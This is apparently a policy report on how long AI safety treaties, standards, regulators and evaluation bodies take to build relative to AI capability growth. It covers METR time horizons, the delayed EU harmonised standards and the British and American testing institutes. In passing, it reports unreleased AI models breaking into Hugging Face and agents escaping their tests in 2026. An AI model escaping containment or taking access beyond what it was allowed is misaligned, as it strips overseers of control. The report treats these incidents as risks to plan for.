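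Forecasts made specifically for AI are sometimes more hopeful. *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS* initially estimates that states would need one to two years of talks to agree on oversight of AI development once policymakers become seriously alarmed, though it accepts researcher Oliver Guest's estimate of four years as a reasonable guideline. Guest also gave a 70% chance that such an agreement could take legal force within six months. None of the 21 agreements outside intellectual property on KEI's list took force in less than nine months. An AI agreement could be faster, though, because many of those treaties needed 20 or more ratifications, and an agreement between a few governments would need far fewer.

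**Defence procurement.** Weapons programmes are much larger than AI safety projects, but both try to keep up with a changing threat. The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that had delivered a first usable capability took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 had yet to deliver and expected to take 149 months. The other 15 had no delivery date or a secret one, so the true average is probably longer.

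GAO blames a process that fixes requirements years in advance, and warns that it can deliver systems that are "already obsolete". The US Army cancelled the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years of development, as part of a drive to stop buying obsolete or ineffective equipment. A faster route, meant to take five years, has often disappointed too. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology, which tends to cause delays. Most AI safety projects would start with the same problem, because the science of testing AI models is also immature.

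The defence record also shows why it matters whether a forecast uses durations or overruns. HSToday's *GAO*, a news report on an earlier assessment, put the average growth in delivery times at 30%. Adding 30% to a 24-month plan gives a forecast of 31 months, whereas using the average duration gives 132. The percentage is the better guide because a small committee and a submarine programme both tend to run late but otherwise have little in common.

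**Committees.** In Kahneman's story, 40% of the curriculum teams gave up and the rest took seven to ten years. The P50, the time by which half of all the teams had finished, is towards the later end of that range, because about five-sixths of the successful teams had finished by then. There is no P80, because only 60% ever finished. These figures come from one expert's memory, so they are weak evidence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. That is a better starting point for formal standards, but it doesn't show how much longer the slowest committees take.

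**New regulators** can open quite quickly once a law exists. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after the law that created it. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, took over its duties in December 2003, 21 months after its founding act. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers two years after the AI Act entered into force. Three cases are too few to estimate a P80, and these intervals exclude the years of politics before each law. A regulator may also have legal powers long before it has enough staff to use them.

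The table applies these classes to one hypothetical safety project with a 24-month plan. The first three rows extend the plan by past overruns, and the others use past durations regardless of the plan.

| Reference class | P50 or typical duration | P80 |
|---|---|---|
| IT projects worldwide | 24 months | 38 months |
| Nuclear projects | 34 months | 49 months |
| British IT projects | 36 months | 58 months |
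| Treaties outside intellectual property, without negotiations | 22 months | 37 months |
| New regulators, from law to powers | 12–24 months | – |
| Formal standards | about 36 months | – |
| Curriculum teams | 7–10 years | never |
| Major US weapons programmes | 11 years (mean) | – |

The forecasts range from one to eleven years, so a planner who wants a particular answer can probably find a reference class that gives it. Planners can best guard against this by choosing the class before looking at its results and publishing the forecast for at least one alternative class.

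For an evaluation body or a standard, the two IT classes are the most useful, because they have actual distributions and involve similar work. Weapons programmes are too large, and the curriculum figures too uncertain, to be more than warnings. Based on the IT classes, a two-year plan has a P50 of two to three years and a P80 of roughly three to five. ISO's three years is at the upper end of that P50 range.

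An international compute governance regime needs a longer forecast because it has to pass through several stages. Negotiation and ratification alone could take almost four years. Governments can save time later by preparing the inspection body while they wait for ratifications, and some arms control treaties got their verification bodies quickly. But inspectors can't settle their methods until negotiators agree on what to inspect.

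## How much does AI change while a safety project is being built?

A safety project with a two-year plan will probably take two or three years, and could take five. Whether its design is still suitable when it is finished depends partly on how much AI has changed by then. The best-known measure of that change is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit, introduced in March 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

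A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. The model is usually several times faster than the expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task six times, and a program usually scores the results.

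METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. When the chance of success is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With the invented values α = 4.9 and β = 0.7, the horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. This model would have a 67% chance of completing a 64-minute task and a 33% chance of completing a 256-minute one. Its chance of success would reach 80% only on tasks of about 32 minutes or less.

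A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in that time, since an employee who knew the project would be faster. The 50% success rate also averages very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

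### Doublings during a build

The longest horizon of any model has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In January 2026, after revising its tasks, METR estimated that it had doubled every 196 days over the whole record, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The new tasks account for some of the apparent acceleration, because the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old ones. But even with the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so growth does seem to have sped up.

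METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

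The useful number for someone building a safety project is how many times the horizon doubles during the build, which is the build time divided by the doubling time. After *n* doublings, the horizon has grown by a factor of 2^*n*. The table applies this calculation to a project planned to take 24 months, assuming the same delays as the British IT projects in the previous section. Half of such projects would finish within 36 months and 80% within 58.

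| Time to build | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3.7 doublings (×13) | 5.6 (×48) | 6.7 (×100) |
| 36 months | 5.6 (×48) | 8.4 (×330) | 10 (×1,000) |
| 58 months | 9.0 (×510) | 13.5 (×11,000) | 16.1 (×71,000) |

At the fastest rate, each year of delay multiplies the change by ten. A 50% overrun, which is ordinary for British IT projects, would extend a two-year project to three years and raise the change from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,000.

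The top row is realistic, since growth on this scale has already happened. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025. METR estimates their horizons at 3.5 minutes and 121 minutes, a 35-fold increase in 25 months. The bottom right of the table is much harder to believe. If the horizon starts at one working week, a 100-fold increase brings it to a task that would take one person about two years, and a 71,000-fold increase brings it to one that would take about 1,400 years.

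Long before that, the measure may stop being very informative. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can divide a month-long software project quite well. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a model that reliably does two-week tasks might manage projects of any size. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to divide the project well.

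Cotra's forecasts also show how hard it is to extend the trend by even one year. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, so the first forecast looks too low and the second may turn out too high, although METR has since changed its tasks.

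The number of doublings also doesn't show whether a design still works. A duty to report serious accidents could still work after all 6.7 doublings. But if a test's hardest tasks take a person two weeks, one more doubling would produce a model that completes half of them. And nobody could have used a particular horizon to predict the escapes that made the AI Act's research exemption outdated.

Even professional AI forecasters don't know which horizon corresponds to which ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used METR's trend to predict when AI will replace human programmers at the leading AI companies. In April 2026, after being impressed by Opus 4.6, one of its forecasters cut their estimate of the horizon this would require from three years to one (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, the group doubted whether any finite horizon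 would mark that point (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

### Objections to the measure

Doublings of AI's time horizon may not all represent equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal units, as a thermometer does for heat. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes a human doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold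 increases.

Outside that range METR's assumption worked well, and Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. But their longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same line. The best models can now do tasks longer than that, so a builder can't assume the next seven doublings will change AI as much as the last seven did.

The human times are uncertain too. In the January version, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

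That is reassuring for builders, because the number of doublings depends on the growth rate and not on any model's exact horizon. But small errors in the growth rate compound. If the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, the factor of 100 over two years becomes 67 or 170. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real growth would be faster.

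Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth models fitted the same data equally well but gave very different forecasts. The newest time horizon estimates are also the least certain, because METR's older tasks had become too easy for the best models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent estimates by up to 20% and older ones by less.

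The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a program can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons were very different. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because computers can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

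METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

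*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with those on real work at OpenAI and Google, using data the companies published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the horizon on real work, based on Naam's ratios, was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

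These comparisons rest on extrapolations from a different index of AI capability, not on METR's measurements of the same models, and real work includes some tasks that no model could complete. Still, these limitations probably don't fully explain such a large gap. The gap is also compatible with OpenAI's announcement, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it now has an automated "research intern" that can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, because a model can succeed at some very long tasks and still fail at more than one in five short ones.

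How much this matters depends on what a safety project is for. A body that tests whether models can hack into computers is testing the kind of task METR measures, so it should plan for something near the fast rate. For a standard on AI that advises doctors or judges, that rate probably overstates how quickly the technology will change.

### Does adoption set the pace instead?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think institutions have much more time than METR's trend suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and the adoption of those products. Invention can be fast, but adoption is slow because people have to change their habits and organisations have to change how they work.

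The essay's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised their workers. The essay cites early signs of a similar lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

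AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. Caution is often justified. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

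Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods isn't directly relevant to AI's effects. If they are right, counting doublings is mostly a mistake, and a safety project that takes five years may still be early. This is plausible for many projects. Hospitals won't replace their diagnostic systems every 3.6 months, so people writing a standard for those systems can work at roughly the hospitals' pace.

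The argument fails for safety projects that deal with models before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were unreleased, so the public had not adopted them. An evaluation body that tests models before release has to keep up with what developers can build, however slowly everyone else adopts it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting delay hardly apply to a developer's use of its own model, even if they count that use as deployment, because an AI company can give a new model to its researchers as soon as it works, without waiting for customers or a medical regulator. Such use may already be speeding up AI progress a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps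 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Forecasts of advanced AI

METR's estimate sharply changed at least one set of forecasts. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. With AI at roughly that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all the group's forecasters expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The update names METR's estimate as the biggest single reason for the change. OpenAI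 has a less ambitious target of an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They warn that a forecast can sound more dramatic than the milestone it predicts. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor think exam results don't show whether AI will replace professional workers.

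The AI Futures Project's milestones are much more demanding than exams. Besides the superhuman researcher, they include AI able to automate all white-collar work, which Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They are forecasting what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor are predicting its effects. Both could be right if organisations took decades to put such AI to work, although Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI advances very suddenly.

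In the AI Futures forecast, a superhuman AI researcher arrives before a two-year project that starts in January 2027 is due to finish. If such a system then sped up AI research further, the doubling time would be even shorter than 3.6 months, though the system might help people finish safety projects sooner. If AI takes decades to transform the economy, projects that deal with widely used AI have more time. But a design can become outdated long before that transformation, as the AI Act's research exemption did.

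## How long do AI safety standards take to write?

Among AI safety projects, delay is easiest to measure for Europe's harmonised AI standards, because their plan, deadlines and results are all public. The first standard took legal effect 41 months after the European Commission requested it, although the Commission had planned for 23. The rest were still unfinished in late October 2026.

### From the proposal to the first standard

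The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. Apart from a few banned practices, the strictest rules were for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models, including the ones behind chatbots, during the later negotiations. The final text appeared in July 2024.

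CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission asked them for standards in May 2023. It now lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concern high-risk systems.

Some sources give April 2025 as the first deadline and others give August 2025. According to the Parliament's note, the original deadline was April, and in June 2025, after it had passed, the Commission changed it to August. Kroet, in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, had already reported in April 2025 that the standards were due in August and that CEN-CENELEC now expected them in 2026. So when the Commission formally adopted the August deadline, the standards bodies had already said they would miss it.

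CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures in October 2025. A year later, the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took legal effect. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to govern, document and monitor its high-risk AI systems.

### How a European standard is made

The table shows the steps and when EN 18286 reached them. The date of the enquiry is approximate.

| Step | What happens | EN 18286 | Months since request |
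|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission lists the legal requirements to cover | May 2023 | 0 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the text | until about November 2025 | about 30 |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies and the public comment on the draft | from about November 2025 | – |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies approve the text | June 2026 | 37 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC issue the standard | July 2026 | 38 |
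| Assessment and citation | The Commission checks the standard and cites it in the Official Journal | October 2026 | 41 |

European Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers but don't write the drafts. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that in the final assessment it checks, among other things, whether the requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible.

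A standard brings the presumption of compliance, and shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, only once it is cited in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, but the citation came on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. October is therefore the better completion date.

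The first standard took 78% longer than its planned 23 months, or 65% longer if measured to its publication in July. Measured against the August 2025 deadline, the overrun was 52%, but this understates the delay because the Commission set that deadline after the original one had passed.

The other standards were 87% over schedule in December 2026, and each further month of delay adds more than four percentage points. CEN and CENELEC aim to have them ready by the end of the year. If they do, and the Commission then takes three months to assess and cite them, as it did with EN 18286, the whole process will have taken 46 months, twice the planned 23.

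### Where the time went

Drafting took up almost three-quarters of the 41 months. The Commission's assessment, which might look like the bureaucratic part, took three months at most.

One reason was that the law kept changing. The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the final text of the Act appeared, so the writers had only nine months between the final text and the April 2025 deadline. The Commission had to amend its request in 2025 to match the final Act.

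The writers also couldn't simply adopt an existing standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, already described how an organisation should manage its use of AI, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable because its aims and concept of risk differed from those of the AI Act. ISO's management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, so a company could manage that risk well and still harm the people its software judges. The AI Act is concerned with the probability and severity of harm.

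Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the committee closely, says the Commission asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". The committee also had limited resources and needed agreement among an unusually diverse membership. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together, which take much longer to fix than unclear wording.

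But EN 18286 was late mostly because its deadline was unrealistic. It took 38 months from request to publication, only two months longer than ISO's usual three years. For the standards that are still unfinished, the short deadline explains a smaller share of the delay with each month that passes.

Other European standards have been late. Smith points to the rules on the cybersecurity of radio equipment, for which harmonised standards arrived only in 2025. Until then, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments instead of checking their own products. Revising the European cement standard has taken more than a decade.

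### Speed against consensus

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures of October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the enquiry could then skip the formal vote.

CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and argued that the process would stay open. The working groups could still comment on each draft, and the public could comment during the enquiry. If a draft skipped the vote, the committee would deal with the comments in the next edition, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

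The committee includes hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among them about working methods, participation and governance. Smith sees a conflict between moving quickly and producing sound standards that most participants support. When a small group writes a draft, it makes many of the important choices before anyone else can object.

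Outsiders already struggled to see who was making those choices. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that more than half of the experts in a committee survey were independent or came from civil society, public authorities and universities. It also admitted that it had no official statistics, and the committee's membership list doesn't show who employs the members. In November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

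Using a small drafting group is easier to defend than skipping the vote, because drafting is the slowest stage. EN 18286 went from the start of its enquiry to the end of its vote in about seven months, so skipping the vote would save only part of that time. But if the enquiry reveals a fault, the committee may publish the faulty text anyway and correct it in the next edition. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, but if it didn't notice the fault, companies could rely on the text until the new edition arrived, which can take a long time, as the cement standard shows.

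The first AI standard, EN 18286, seems to have avoided the risk of being outdated before it is finished. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal vote on it that closed on 11 June 2026.

### Postponing the law

The missing standards also delayed the law. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force and postponed them. Rules for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment software, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

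Parliament adopted its position on the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June, according to the text from the Council of the EU (2026). The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July and published it on 24 July. The date in the Parliament's note for adoption by both institutions, 29 May, must be a mistake.

According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and member states were late in setting up their own authorities and assessment systems.

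Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date doesn't change the requirements.

This criticism is partly fair, but the standards' writers needed the extra time. Besides postponing rules, the Omnibus banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, a problem that had grown since the Act passed. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, so the amendment took about eight months, while the original Act took more than three years. The EU can evidently update the Act quite quickly when its institutions agree on what to change.

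The British IT projects used earlier as a reference class give a rough idea of whether the extra time is enough. If the remaining standards overran by 140%, the 80th percentile for those projects, they would be ready in December 2027, the month the first postponed rules start to apply.

That outcome is more likely than it sounds. The standards have already overrun by 87%, and fewer than half of the British projects overran by that much. One in five overran by more than 140%, so of the projects that were as late as the standards are now, more than two in five went on to exceed 140%. The standards' chances are probably better than that, since CEN and CENELEC are aiming for the end of 2026. But companies need months to put a standard into practice, so even one that arrives in mid-2027 would leave them little time.

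### Faster routes, and what they gave up

Governments and companies have written other rules for AI much faster.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took 25 months to write its AI Risk Management Framework. A law enacted on 1 January 2021 gave it two years, and it published the framework on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary and helps organisations identify and manage the risks of an AI system, but leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable. It came out two months after ChatGPT. The framework was still usable 18 months later, but it needed a supplement on generative AI, which NIST published in July 2024.

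**The Code of Practice** for general-purpose models took about nine months. The AI Act required a code because its rules for these models applied from August 2025, long before any standard could be ready. Drafting started on 30 September 2024, and the independent experts in charge published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's target date.

The European standards have taken longer than the Code because a standards committee has to reach a consensus. Participants in the Code could comment on drafts, but the experts in charge chose the final wording. The number of people involved doesn't fully explain the delay, since almost a thousand contributed to the Code.

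The Code's drafters gave up some legal certainty for speed. A company can use the Code to show compliance, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard does. The drafters also left some important details open. One commitment requires a developer to assign responsibility for owning serious risks, monitoring them, overseeing the work and providing assurance that it is being done properly. Fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still working out how to interpret that commitment, and offered developers a detailed checklist.

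By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them in January 2027, and the first took as long as EN 18286, that standard would take effect in June 2030. The Code will probably have to serve in place of a standard until then.

**The White House Accord** is faster still. Six companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It originally had no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to some. By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, four months after the signing, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls.

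The Accord gave up the most, since it is voluntary, each company sets its own internal standards, and the auditors have no deadline. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of the deal as "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in it and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one.

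The Accord does have the advantage of being recent. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it includes protections against unintended access to computer systems. AI agents had gained such access a few months earlier, when they escaped from their tests.

| Document | Time taken | Who settles the content | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
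| EN 18286 | 41 months | Standards committee, by consensus, with a check by the Commission | Presumption of compliance |
| NIST framework | 25 months | Government agency | None |
| Code of Practice | about 9 months | Independent experts, after consultation | Helps to show compliance, without a presumption |
| Accord's minimum standards | 4 months (planned) | Each company | None |

The faster documents needed fewer people's agreement, and most of them also decided less. NIST left the acceptable level of risk to each organisation, and the Accord leaves almost everything to the companies. The Code looks like the best compromise for general-purpose models. It decides much more than the Accord does, and its drafters finished while the models they had in mind were still in use.

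### Does the finished standard fit today's agents?

Between the Commission's request in May 2023 and late 2026, the best models' time horizon grew very roughly 700-fold. EN 18286 has probably survived this change quite well, because its requirements apply to a company's procedures rather than a model's abilities. A company that sells an agent for sorting job applications can still document how it works, put someone in charge of it and monitor it after the sale. Those tasks are harder with an agent than with a simple scoring program, but no less useful.

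Standards fit agents without a fixed purpose even less well. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that the high-risk category consists of particular uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent with access to a manager's email might book flights one day and reject job applicants the next. If its developer never intended it for recruitment, it could be unclear whether the developer had to follow the standard at all.

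Even an up-to-date edition of EN 18286 would not have applied to the agents that escaped from tests in 2026, because the standard is for providers of high-risk systems and the agents were general-purpose models that their developers were still testing. The Commission's AI Office does follow such developments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. But nobody is writing a harmonised standard for general-purpose models that could use this information.

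Agents will probably cause more trouble for the unfinished standards, which deal more directly with how a system behaves. Human oversight is fairly easy to specify when a program produces a score and a person makes the decision, but much harder when an agent takes hundreds of steps in an hour. The Commission also wants reproducible tests, but an agent may do the same task differently each time.

Because these standards were not finished in April 2025, their drafters can still adapt them to agents. But that would require more drafting, which is already the slowest stage.

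## Do evaluation bodies and their tests keep up with the models?

Unlike a standards committee, an evaluation body can change its tests without asking 35 countries to agree, so it can outlast any one test. The British, American and European bodies are all still operating two or three years after they were founded, while some of the tests they rely on have lasted only a few months.

### How Britain built a testing body in months

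Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In June 2023, the science department had only one AI researcher, as AISI's chair recalled a year later. In late October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, which opened a week later at an international summit. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

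According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, AISI was meant to keep progress in AI from catching Britain and the world "off guard". By 5 February 2024, it had started testing models before their release. If an evaluation body is finished when it runs its first test, AISI took just over three months from Sunak's announcement, or nine and a half from the taskforce's announcement. The longer figure is fairer, because the taskforce hired the first staff.

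Either way, this was much faster than the two to three years a two-year plan would take, judging by past IT projects. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* reports two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations in February 2024. AISI had more than 30 researchers by that May and now has over 100 technical staff.

AISI could start quickly because it is part of an existing government department and needed no new law, and because the leading developers had agreed to let it test their models. But without a law, it cannot force a company to hand over a model.

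### The American and European bodies

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The first test it published, a year later, was done jointly with Britain on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Trump administration dropped AI security reviews that it considered too burdensome.

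The administration later reversed course. Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. CAISI then arranged new voluntary tests with developers, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House was also considering mandatory reviews of all new models. By October 2026, CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

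Politics has changed the American body's name twice and its priorities at least as often, but it still tests models. In July 2026, it and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The international network of such bodies has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include Britain, the US and the EU. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network finished its first guidance on best practice in July, about two years after it began.

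The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024, but the Office didn't get its enforcement powers until August 2026. The unit that uses those powers had 36 people, about a third as many as AISI's technical staff. METR gives the Office technical help.

| Body | Announced or created | Milestone | Time taken | Can it compel access to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 (taskforce), October 2023 (institute) | First tests under way by February 2024 | 9.5 or 3 months | No |
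| US body, now on its third name | November 2023 | First published test, November 2024 | 12 months | No |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Power to evaluate models, August 2026 | 30 months | Yes |

The milestones aren't quite the same, because the European one is a legal power and the others are tests. But the European body, the only one that can demand access to a model, took by far the longest to start.

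### How long do the tests last?

METR's test suites have the best-documented lifespans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first suite in March of that year. Most of the tasks behind its results took people eight hours or less. OpenAI's o3, released a month later, had a time horizon of about two hours, so after two more doublings the best models would have reached eight hours, the length of the longest of these tasks.

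METR released an enlarged test suite in January 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models did so well that it could barely distinguish between them. In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

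In the six months before much longer tasks arrived on 20 November, METR had no suite that could reliably measure the strongest models. At the recent rate, those models' time horizon would have doubled almost twice in that time.

A rough calculation shows why the enlarged suite aged so quickly. The time a suite has left is about

doubling time × log₂(longest task it measures reliably / longest horizon of any model)

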